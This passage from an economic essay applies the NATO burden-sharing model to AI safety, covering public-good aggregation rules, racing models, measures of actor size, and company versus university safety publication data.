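The comparison with 1964 is rough, because that row uses Olson and Zeckhauser's data on national product and the alliance has since more than doubled its membership. It shows that the gap was wider in 2014 than in 1964 and has since narrowed a great deal. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis from an Estonian research institute, puts this year's spending at $850 billion for the United States and $634 billion for Europe and Canada, whose share of the total has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7%. The rank correlation misses most of this change because it gives Luxembourg the same weight as Germany. The largest member can therefore still pay more than its share even when there is no general link between size and effort across the alliance.

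The joint-product model can explain the Baltic states' spending, because American forces elsewhere are a poor substitute for troops on their own borders. The 1966 model's exception for extreme insecurity can also explain it. A third possibility is that the Baltic governments expect less help from the United States, which wants Europe to take more responsibility for its own defence. The spending figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

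The original hypothesis could also hold if the Baltic states valued defence so highly that they counted as "large" in the model's sense. They would have to place a higher absolute value on the common defence than the United States does, which is a very demanding condition because their economies are tiny by comparison. And if researchers judge who values a good most by who paid most, no result could contradict the hypothesis.

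Current figures also reflect political targets. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies pledged to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core needs such as troops and weapons and up to 1.5% for related spending such as protecting infrastructure and networks. They agreed to submit annual plans and to review progress in 2029. Spain opted out, saying it could meet its military needs with 2.1%. NATO expects five allies to reach the core target this year and 17 to reach the target for related spending (*Defence Investment Update*, 2026).

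The pledge sets the same percentage for small and large allies. Each government still pays the full price of its own forces, so this is not marginal cost sharing, but it does make contributions less voluntary. Countries seem to respond to such targets. ICDS counts ten allies that will spend only slightly more than 2%, the target NATO adopted in 2014. Without a target, they would probably not have ended up so close together. If the allies keep their promises, their percentages will converge by 2035, whether or not the model is right about what they would have done on their own.

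### What a test on AI has to control for

NATO's history suggests that exposure and concern can matter more than size. A test on AI should therefore measure how much each company or state worries about AI risks, using evidence other than its safety spending. That evidence could be what a company's founders and directors said before it had much money to spend, or how heavily a state relies on AI systems built abroad. Income per head matters too, because a rich small country can fund an AI safety institute more easily than a poor large one.

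Researchers should treat private benefits the same way for every actor. If they discount a small company's safety work because it attracts customers, they should also discount a large company's work that helps it win government contracts. Such benefits are often impossible to quantify, so it is more practical to copy the infrastructure comparison and look at the same actors across different kinds of safety work. A company that tests its own products gains directly from the results, whereas a general testing tool that it gives away also helps its rivals. If large companies contribute more for their size only to the tools, a plausible explanation is that smaller companies rely on them. If they do so only in testing their own products, private benefit is the more likely explanation.

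Shared commitments can hide the effect of an actor's size on its contribution. If several AI companies promised to devote the same percentage of their computing capacity to safety, similar percentages would show that they had kept the promise, but little about what each would have devoted without it. Contributions made under a shared pledge, a legal duty or a fee (a later section covers fees for AI oversight) should therefore be counted separately from voluntary ones.

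Because there are so few leading AI developers, one or two of them could sway a correlation even more than in NATO, where two of 14 countries produced much of the 1964 result. Researchers should calculate any correlation for AI with and without the largest actor, and report that actor's share of the total cost and of the total resources. They should also use data from several years, since testing NATO only in 1964 would have supported the hypothesis, while testing it only in 1990 would have given no support.

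## Which parts of AI safety fit the model

The 1966 model assumes that nobody can deny an ally the alliance's protection, and that a unit of defence is equally useful whoever paid for it. Some kinds of AI safety work have both features, and others have only one or neither. How well the model fits a kind of work depends on whether the producer can keep others from using it, what the producer gains from it privately, and how one actor's efforts combine with another's.

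### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety to a stable climate, the eradication of disease and a low risk of world war, which benefit people everywhere. They distinguish the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable, from the tools that help supply it, such as technical standards, testing frameworks and research. No one can exclude a country from the benefit of preventing an AI disaster. But the owner of a tool can patent it or keep it secret, and some tools are useless without scarce expertise. AI safety can therefore be a public good even if much of the work that goes into it is not.

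International groups disagree about which part of AI safety is the public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice. Blomquist and colleagues read the scientists' statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration, which Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson and other experts put forward in 2024, instead emphasises scientific understanding of AI, and a Chinese working report from the same year emphasises the capacity to govern it. The choice affects who counts as a contributor, because a state with no AI industry can do little for technical safety but may do a lot for international rules.

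AI companies can benefit from each other's safety work in two ways. A company that makes its own model safer protects everyone the model might have harmed, even if it keeps its methods secret. If it publishes the methods, other companies can apply them to their own models. Publication matters more for the exploitation hypothesis, because a rival's safe model does not make a small developer's model safer. The small developer can skip the research only if it has access to someone else's results.

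### How efforts combine

Olson and Zeckhauser treated the level of the public good as the sum of the allies' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) noted that economists had traditionally treated all public goods this way, and described two other aggregation rules. The largest single contribution determines the level of the good under a best-shot rule, and the smallest does under a weakest-link rule.

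Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the sum of the builders' efforts, or only on the wall's lowest point if attackers can get over it there. If the city has several walls, its defence depends only on the highest one.

The table below applies the three rules to the earlier example of two actors with incomes of 100 and 90, each of which would spend 20% of its income on the good if it were alone.

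| Rule | Larger actor gives | Smaller actor gives | Level of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15.6 (15.6% of income) | 5.6 (6.2%) | 21.1 |
| Best shot, if the larger provides it | 20 (20%) | 0 | 20 |
| Best shot, if the smaller provides it | 0 | 18 (20%) | 18 |
| Weakest link | 18 (18%) | 18 (20%) | 18 |

In this example, a best-shot good has two possible outcomes. If the larger actor provides 20 units, the smaller has no reason to add anything. But if the smaller provides 18, the larger would have to spend 20 to raise the level by only 2, so it provides nothing. Varian says that only the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute to a best-shot good, but that need not be true when actors are close in size. The smaller actor's income would have to fall below about 41 before the larger always preferred to provide the good itself.

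Under the weakest-link rule, the larger actor would like 20 units, but anything it gives above the smaller actor's 18 achieves nothing. Both give 18, which is a larger percentage of the smaller actor's income, so the exploitation hypothesis fails. Any lower level would also be stable if both actors chose it, because neither could raise the level alone. Varian expects them to settle on 18, the highest stable level, because both prefer it.

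Hirshleifer found that the undersupply of a public good tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, where participants chose their contributions in turn. As expected, participants relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

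### When a large actor gains by subsidising a small one

A weakest-link good gives a rich actor a selfish reason to help a poor one. If their incomes are 100 and 10, each gives 2, which is 2% of the richer actor's income and 20% of the poorer one's. The richer actor would pay for a higher level, but it can't raise the level alone.

*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) works out when a donor gains from a gift in this situation. In the example, the larger actor gains from giving only if the smaller actor's income is less than a fifth of its own. With incomes of 100 and 10, the best gift is about 8.3. The smaller actor uses 1.7 of it to raise its contribution to 3.7, which the larger matches, and keeps the other 6.7.

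The larger actor would do better to pay for the smaller one's contribution directly. It would then spend 20% of its income to buy 10 units for each of them, and the smaller actor would pay nothing. The burden would again be uneven, as in the original model, but this time because the larger actor chose to help. Jayaraman and Kanbur also thought that a donor could achieve more by tying its aid to a purpose, but only if it could enforce the agreement. Under the best-shot rule, they found that the donor should do the work itself instead of making a gift.

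Their example from medicine carries over well to AI. Developing a vaccine is probably a best-shot good, while immunisation is closer to a weakest-link good, because the country with the least immunisation determines how far the disease can persist. In the same way, one developer can discover a safeguard for everyone, but each developer has to apply it to its own models.

### The kinds of safety work

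The table below is a rough classification, and several of its entries are debatable.

| Kind of work | Can the producer exclude others? | Private benefit | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | Reputation, often better products | Best shot, with some adding up |
| Unpublished research | Yes | Better products, a lead over rivals | None, since others cannot use it |
| A company's tests of its own model | From the results, but not from the added safety | High | Weakest link across models |
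| Tests by AI safety institutes | From the results, if it keeps them confidential | National security, expertise | Sum |
| Shared risk assessments | No | Low, apart from influence | Best shot |
| Released tools | No | Reputation, influence over standards | Best shot |
| Preventing misuse | No | Fewer scandals | Weakest link |

Published research fits the original model most closely, though not perfectly. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system will behave, could be best-shot goods. Most research is more cumulative, since a modest improvement to someone else's method is still useful. In either case, a small developer can wait for others to do the work.

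A small AI developer may not be able to use the results of published safety research. Jayaraman and Kanbur ask whether research that rich countries do for poor ones suits the poor countries' needs, whether those countries can get it freely, and whether they have the capacity to use it. A small developer could run into the same problems. A method that needs a large team, or that works only on very large models, is of little use to it even if anyone can read the paper.

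#### Secrecy

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. The results may help competitors build more capable models or benefit foreign governments, and writing a paper takes effort. Publishing some defences would also show attackers how to get around them. Research into interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works internally, is relatively safe to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* states confidently that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but is much less certain about why.

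Secrecy makes the burden more even in the model because small actors have less of others' work to rely on. If only half of each actor's contribution is useful to the other, then under the sum rule the actor with an income of 100 contributes 15.2% of it and the actor with an income of 90 contributes 13.2%. If they share everything, the figures are 15.6% and 6.2%. Delayed publication has a similar effect, since a small developer must produce its own results or do without until the others' are published.

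Research budgets can therefore exaggerate how much large developers do for everyone else. Unpublished research may still protect the public by making the company's own model safer, but it doesn't help smaller developers make theirs safer, and the company should not get credit for helping them.

#### Private benefits

Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial incentives for safety research. Such research can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential staff, help the company comply with regulations, and make its products more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful.

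Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often depend on advanced capabilities or help create them. They think some safety work is fairly easy to separate from capabilities, including monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident response procedures. Other work, such as research on supervising very advanced systems, is harder to separate. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

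The exploitation hypothesis applies best to research with little private benefit. Delaney and colleagues named three areas in which leading companies had published few or no papers by mid-2024 and had weak incentives to do more:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of AI deception and other worrying behaviour;
- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks of AI systems interacting with each other;
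- safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe from the start.

They expected progress in these areas to be slow without support from governments, charities or universities. If they were right, large companies may contribute a lot to safety research overall but leave some of its purest public goods to others. Differences in private benefit can explain why companies would fund some kinds of safety research and not others, whereas company size cannot.

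#### Testing and tools

A company's tests of its own AI model do not fit the 1966 model well. The tests protect outsiders, but they are a poor substitute for tests of another company's AI model, which may have different abilities and flaws. A small developer that relies on a large one's test results takes a risk with its own product.

When a small firm builds its product on a large company's model, the large company's safety work becomes part of that product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build on it. In this analysis, the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of its work. The other firms benefit from that work but still invest in safety themselves, and competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits.

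Shared risk assessments and released tools are much closer to pure public goods, because one good assessment can serve many governments and one good testing tool can serve many developers. Blomquist and colleagues point out that these tools, unlike clean air, need active maintenance. The first release may be a best-shot contribution, but small improvements from many users can add up afterwards.

AI safety institutes produce a mixture of goods. If an institute finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the fix protects everyone the flaw could have harmed, including people in countries that paid nothing. The institute may have to keep the details confidential so that attackers cannot use them, and then other developers learn little. Its staff also give their own government expertise that other governments do not get.

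#### Preventing misuse

Someone who wants to misuse AI can look for the least protected model that is capable enough for the task. If one developer's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, another's may comply. Protection then depends on the weakest safeguards among sufficiently capable models, so a small developer becomes the weakest link only once its models are good enough to be dangerous.

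The weakest-link rule is only an approximation. Strong safeguards on the most popular models still stop people who don't know about the alternatives or don't bother to look for them. But the rule fits determined attackers fairly well, especially when capable open-weight models are available, because users can remove the safeguards from these models.

Varian shows that adding actors with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because it raises the chance that one of them finds safety very expensive. By the same logic, misuse becomes harder to prevent as more developers build capable models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly argues that compliance by the major actors is not enough in systems of interacting AI agents. Regulators usually concentrate on the largest firms, but they also need to reach the small ones in a weakest-link problem.

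A large developer might therefore give away its safeguards, or pay to test a smaller developer's model, out of self-interest, because fewer attacks would mean less damage to the whole industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a government mandate might even raise frontier developers' profits if it prevented an accident that destroyed public trust in AI. Such help would still cost the large developer money, but it would get something in return.

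### When the large actors create the risk

The main objection to comparing AI safety with NATO is that NATO faced an outside threat, while the largest AI developers build many of the systems whose risks they study. A company that spends money to stop its own model from doing harm may simply be paying part of the cost of its product. Similarly, an oil company that cleans up its own spill may spend far more on beaches than its smaller competitors do, but it is not paying their share of a common cost.

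The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure, because the cost of developing an AI system doesn't include the harm the system does to third parties. One of its examples is AI-generated intimate imagery, where the harm falls on the people depicted without their consent.

Suppose a new model would do 100 units of harm to outsiders, and its developer spends 30 on safeguards that reduce the harm to 40. In a comparison of safety spending, the developer counts as contributing 30. But leaving aside any benefits of the model, outsiders are still 40 worse off than if the developer had never built it.

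Looking only at spending can also leave out the most important decision, which is how fast to develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each benefits from moving faster but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

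In Gan's main scenario, the developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing capacity they put into capability research, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each used 25% of its computing capacity for safety instead of 5%, the probability would fall only to 53.6%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk, but they show how a fivefold increase in safety effort could reduce the danger much less than slowing down together would.

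*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) links the danger more closely to the leading firm. In its model of two firms, the risk depends on how far the leader's AI capabilities exceed what safety research and institutions can handle. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The follower adds no danger directly, so the leader has little basis for complaining that the follower does too little for safety. But the follower may add danger indirectly, by giving the leader a reason to hurry. Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers.

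The objection also affects the rank-correlation test. If larger developers build more dangerous models, they may have to spend a larger percentage of their resources on safety even if no one else relies on their work. The correlation would then be positive, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason.

#### What smaller developers still gain

Smaller developers can benefit from this work whatever the reason for it. A large company may study deception only because it is worried about its own model, but its findings can help a small company whose model has a similar design.

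Small developers can also create risks by releasing capable open-weight models or by adapting someone else's model in a way that weakens its safeguards. They then have to deal with those risks, which costs less if a larger company has already worked out how. In that case, the larger company's safety work addresses the risks from its own models and also gives other developers methods they can use.

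This reply is convincing for general methods and tools but much less so for a company's tests of its own model. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether anyone else would have needed the work if the company had never built its model. If not, the work is best counted as a cost of the company's own hazard. Other developers would often still have needed the general research, because they face similar problems.

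Varian's analysis of liability suggests a similar division, in which large developers would pay for the risks they create and small ones would still have to take adequate care. When efforts add up, the efficient fine for a failure equals the harm to everyone else and falls on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For an advanced model, that is probably its developer. Under the weakest-link rule, fining one party is not enough, and a court must set a standard of care that everyone has to meet.

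#### Shared responsibility and accountability

People often hold leading AI developers and states responsible for safety, which gives those actors a clear moral reason to act. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good may weaken that reason by making safety everyone's responsibility, so they insist that the leading actors remain accountable. They suggest building on national and regional rules first, partly because these make it clearer who is responsible for what.

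AI safety has been compared to climate change. Most AI risks may originate in a handful of countries, but the consequences could reach all of them. In climate negotiations, developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Critics of global agreements have objected to uniform duties for a problem that countries did not create equally. A small country could make the same objection if the United States or China accused it of "free-riding" and asked it to pay more for AI safety.

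But strict demands on large developers could backfire. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research if others expect them to pay all the costs and share the results. This concern is strongest for general research, which helps competitors. It is a much weaker reason to help a company pay to make its own model safe, because the company would have to do that work even without competitors. A small state could therefore owe a contribution to shared research but not to the safety of a particular company's product.

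## Choosing what to divide safety effort by

The richest AI company may not be the one whose models pose the greatest danger. Whether an actor does too much or too little for its size therefore depends on which measure of size researchers divide its contribution by.

Sandler and Murdoch used two principles from public finance to assess NATO allies' contributions. Ability to pay compares an ally's contribution with what it can afford, and benefit received compares it with what the ally gains. For AI safety, an actor's contribution should also be compared with the risk it creates. The first two comparisons address the exploitation hypothesis, and the third addresses whether developers pay for their own hazards.

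### One set of budgets, three verdicts

Suppose three invented AI companies spend $400 million, $150 million and $25 million a year on safety.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $400 million | $150 million | $25 million |
| Revenue | $40 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| AI chips in use | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Users | 400 million | 200 million | 20 million |
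| Safety budget as % of revenue | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Safety budget per chip | $400 | $300 | $125 |
| Safety budget per user | $1.00 | $0.75 | $1.25 |

Smaller companies give a larger percentage of their revenue to safety, so the burden is regressive by that measure. It is progressive when safety effort is divided by chips, with larger companies contributing more per chip, as the exploitation hypothesis predicts. Safety effort per user shows no trend with company size.

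The large company spends 16 times as much on safety as the small one. It has 40 times the revenue but only 5 times the chips, so it spends less on safety per dollar of revenue but more per chip. The two measures would give opposite results whenever the large company spends between 5 and 40 times as much on safety as the small one.

Chinese AI developers are small by revenue, but much less so by the harm that someone could do with their models. According to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

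### Measures for states

GDP is the usual measure of a state's ability to pay, but its use is "always questionable", according to an article on burden-sharing in E-International Relations. GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for local prices give different comparisons, and neither shows how rich people are on average. GDP can also be a proxy for how much a state benefits, though population may be a better one if the main danger is to lives.

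Researchers can check whether such choices affect their results. When Sandler and Murdoch added openness to trade to their estimate of each ally's benefits from NATO, they still found no significant mismatch between benefits and costs.

Public research spending is a narrower measure of ability to pay. Dividing safety spending by it shows how much priority a government gives AI safety within its science budget. But a government that cut all its other research would look more generous without spending anything extra on safety.

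Private AI investment is closer to a measure of risk created. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared it with the funding of AI safety institutes in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), and concluded that American investment in safety did not match American investment in AI. That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but it is weak evidence of what the government could afford, because the money belongs to private investors and the government can tax only some of the proceeds.

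The computing capacity installed on a state's territory reflects how much AI activity the state could regulate more than how much it could pay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private industry's AI supercomputers had outpaced those of governments and universities. A data centre may also belong to a foreign company and serve foreign users.

The number of frontier models a country produces is the most direct measure of the risk it creates, although it counts a barely dangerous model the same as a very dangerous one. A bigger problem is that most states produce none, and safety effort can't be divided by zero. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. With two large states and many ties among the rest, this measure is a poor basis for a rank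 correlation.

### Measures for companies

Revenue is the simplest measure of a company's ability to pay. It also partly reflects how much the company benefits from safety, since a company with large sales has more to lose if an accident turns the public against AI. But revenue can change faster than budgets. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. By the second quarter of 2026, it had reached a rate of about $46 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A safety budget of $100 million would be 2.2% of revenue at the 2025 level but 0.2% at the later rate, so budget and revenue have to cover the same period.

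Profit might seem a better guide to what a company can afford, but Anthropic's accounts show how unstable it is. For the first half of 2026, the company reported all of these:

- a net loss of $80.7 billion;
- an operating loss of $693 million;
- an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Net profit would therefore make Anthropic seem less able to fund safety work when its valuation rose.

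Dividing a company's spending on safety research by its total research spending shows how it prioritizes safety relative to capabilities, which matters a great deal for the danger. However, a company can score well while doing very little research of any kind.

Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is a rough proxy for how capable and therefore how dangerous the model may be. It is only part of a company's total computing capacity, though the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving users. Final training runs used only part of the research half.

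Staff numbers suit comparisons of safety teams, but staff and revenue can grow at very different rates. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If its safety team had stayed the same share of staff, safety employees per dollar of revenue would have fallen by nearly four-fifths.

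The number of users shows how many people a faulty product could affect. It is less useful for catastrophic risks, because a single user might be enough to cause an attack and a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it.

All these measures are harder to apply to a laboratory inside a larger company. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's advertising profits, so Google's revenue is the better measure of DeepMind's ability to pay. But counting all of Google's computing capacity would overstate the risk DeepMind creates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a best guess that DeepMind uses slightly under half of that capacity.

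### What to count as safety spending

An actor's contribution is often harder to measure than its size. Governments tend to announce totals for several years, and sometimes do not say how many. When the Center for AI Policy compared AI safety institutes in 2024, the United States had announced the least money, at most $10 million, but ranked around the middle once the group converted the totals to annual amounts. The European Union had not specified a period for its initial budget, so the group assumed five years. If the true period were three years, annual spending would be two-thirds higher. The US figure was also an authorised maximum, so the government may have spent less.

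Currency conversion does not affect a budget's share of GDP if both are in the same currency, but mixing conversion methods can distort it. If prices in a country are half the American level, adjusting for prices doubles its GDP. Dividing a budget converted at market exchange rates by this adjusted GDP would halve the country's apparent effort. To compare several years, Sandler and Murdoch removed each country's own inflation and then converted everything at the average exchange rate for 1998, which prevented currency swings from looking like changes in effort.

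For companies, the largest uncertainty is whether to count alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, as a safety cost. It makes the model safer, but few customers would pay for a model without it. If a company spends $50 million on general safety research and $200 million on alignment training, its safety budget is $250 million if alignment training counts and $50 million if it doesn't.

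Company accounts do not show outsiders how much computing goes to safety. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

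The best solution is probably to publish a low figure that excludes alignment training and a high figure that includes it. If including alignment training multiplied every company's budget by the same amount, the companies would rank the same on both figures. The choice of figure matters if the multiple varies with company size, for example because large companies do far more alignment training while small ones adapt models that someone else has already trained.

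An undisclosed budget should not count as zero. Leaving out companies that don't disclose their budgets can also mislead, because a company with an impressive budget has more reason to publish it. Researchers can instead calculate the result with both the lowest and highest plausible figures, and draw a conclusion only if it holds for both.

Combining different kinds of contribution creates another problem. The US Department of Defense used to rank allies separately on defence, peacekeeping and foreign aid. Sandler and Murdoch objected to averaging such ranks, because a high rank for a small expense would cancel out a low rank for a huge one. They instead divided total spending by GDP, and still found no link with size. For AI safety, a state that pays generously towards a shared report should not get as much credit as one that pays for a whole institute. But total spending can miss unusually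 valuable contributions. E-International Relations cites research showing that small NATO members often made up for low defence spending by doing more in specific missions.

### Ratios, rankings and elasticities

A simple ratio, such as safety spending as a percentage of revenue, is easy to understand and shows how large a gap is. A rank correlation summarises all the actors at once and is not very sensitive to extreme values or small errors, but it ignores the size of the gaps. In the invented example, the rank correlation is −1 for revenue, 1 for chips and −0.5 for users. With only three actors, however, a perfect order in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six.

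The elasticity of spending with respect to size is the percentage by which safety spending rises when an actor's size rises by 1%. Researchers can estimate it by plotting the logarithm of spending against the logarithm of size and finding the slope. An elasticity of 1 means spending is proportional to size, and a higher value means larger actors spend more relative to their size. In the example, the elasticity is about 0.75 when size is measured by revenue, 1.7 by chips and 0.9 by users.

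Elasticity uses the actual amounts, so it shows how strong a pattern is. Its main drawback here is that it excludes actors that contribute nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Those actors are the clearest cases of the behaviour that the exploitation hypothesis predicts. A rank correlation can include them as ties.

Errors in the size measure affect all of these methods. If a company's revenue figure is too high, the company looks larger and its safety percentage looks smaller. Random errors in revenue can therefore make the burden look more regressive than it is. Ranking the companies by a separate size measure, such as revenue from another year, reduces the problem.

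None of these methods can establish much with a small sample. For 1988, Sandler and Murdoch found a correlation of 0.31 between the size of 15 allies and their defence burdens, which chance would produce about 27% of the time. With ten companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to pass the usual test for a positive link. If the true correlation were 0.5, close to the NATO figure for 1964, a study of ten companies would miss it about three times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 25 companies. If a study of ten companies found a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9.

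A single company can also determine whether the correlation is significant. If ten companies followed the predicted order exactly, the correlation would be 1. If the smallest company instead gave the largest percentage and the other nine stayed in order, the correlation would fall to 0.45, which is not significant.

Elasticity works better only if the companies differ greatly in size. Suppose their revenues range from $1 billion to $100 billion and their safety budgets typically differ from the trend by a factor of two. An estimated elasticity of 1.2 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5, which includes 1, the value for proportionate sharing. If the largest company were only five times the size of the smallest, the interval would be about 0.2 to 2.2.

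### The quality of capacity data

Epoch AI has the best public estimates of companies' computing capacity. It converts each developer's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The table shows its December 2025 estimates from the AI Chip Users explorer.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
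| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Several intervals overlap, so even the order is uncertain, and the largest central estimate is less than three times the smallest. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time, measured in electrical power. For the others, Epoch AI relies more on financial filings, outside estimates and its own analysis of data centres, and *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork. The estimates cover no Chinese developers.

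Epoch AI's *AI companies* covers revenue, funding, staff, users and computing costs. It relies on public statements and press reports, and it omits Alibaba, one of China's most important developers. Some of its revenue figures extrapolate a full year from a recent month or quarter. Its staff numbers for Google cover mainly the AI division, but those for OpenAI include support staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, is a better source for that company. OpenAI has filed its S-1 only confidentially.

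National computing data are worse. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, and Epoch AI has since deprecated it. The public version omits the names of Chinese sites and rounds their figures. Epoch AI thinks the overall distribution is broadly representative, but the data are out of date because the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months.

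The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts cloud-computing zones and classifies each by the best type of chip it offers. A zone with a few advanced chips therefore counts the same as one with many thousands. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* tracks chips by company but lists a significant minority of them under "Other".

For states, GDP is therefore the safest main measure. AI capacity can serve as a check where the differences between states are too large for gaps in the data to matter. For companies, revenue is available for more developers than computing capacity is, but it would be unwise to trust a result that holds for only one of the two measures.

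## Who publishes AI safety research

Companies now build over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but universities write more of the published safety papers. The leading companies attract more citations. Three companies publish nearly all the safety research from AI developers, and the most prolific of them is not the largest.

Publications are the easiest contribution to count, because anyone can look them up, whereas companies rarely disclose their safety budgets. But publication counts measure cost only roughly, since one paper may take a student a summer and another may take a large team a year and a great deal of computing.

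### Papers and citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The study drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) published from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

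Ranking by citations reverses the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI lose most of their lead when ranked by number of papers.

Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives an institution credit for a paper and its citations in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half the paper and half the citations. Many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so crediting each institution with the whole paper would exaggerate its output. An author with several employers is counted under only one of them. The method gives every author of a paper equal credit, regardless of how much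 each contributed.

This adjustment reduces the universities' safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255. The universities lose more because more of their co-authors work elsewhere. But the companies' share of the total rises only from 33% to 37%, so shared authorship does not explain why the companies lead in citations.

This is because the average company paper gets far more citations. The table shows the adjusted figures for all generative AI research, including safety.

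| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Other four universities | 1,872 | 42,127 | 23 |

A single highly cited paper can change these totals substantially. The data omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

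The companies also concentrate on popular topics, especially alignment and testing. Even after Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

Company research has a similar advantage in AI generally. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The companies' lead in safety citations may therefore have little to do with safety. They may do better research, have more computing capacity, or get more attention. Industry-funded papers also cite one another disproportionately, which may explain some of the lead.

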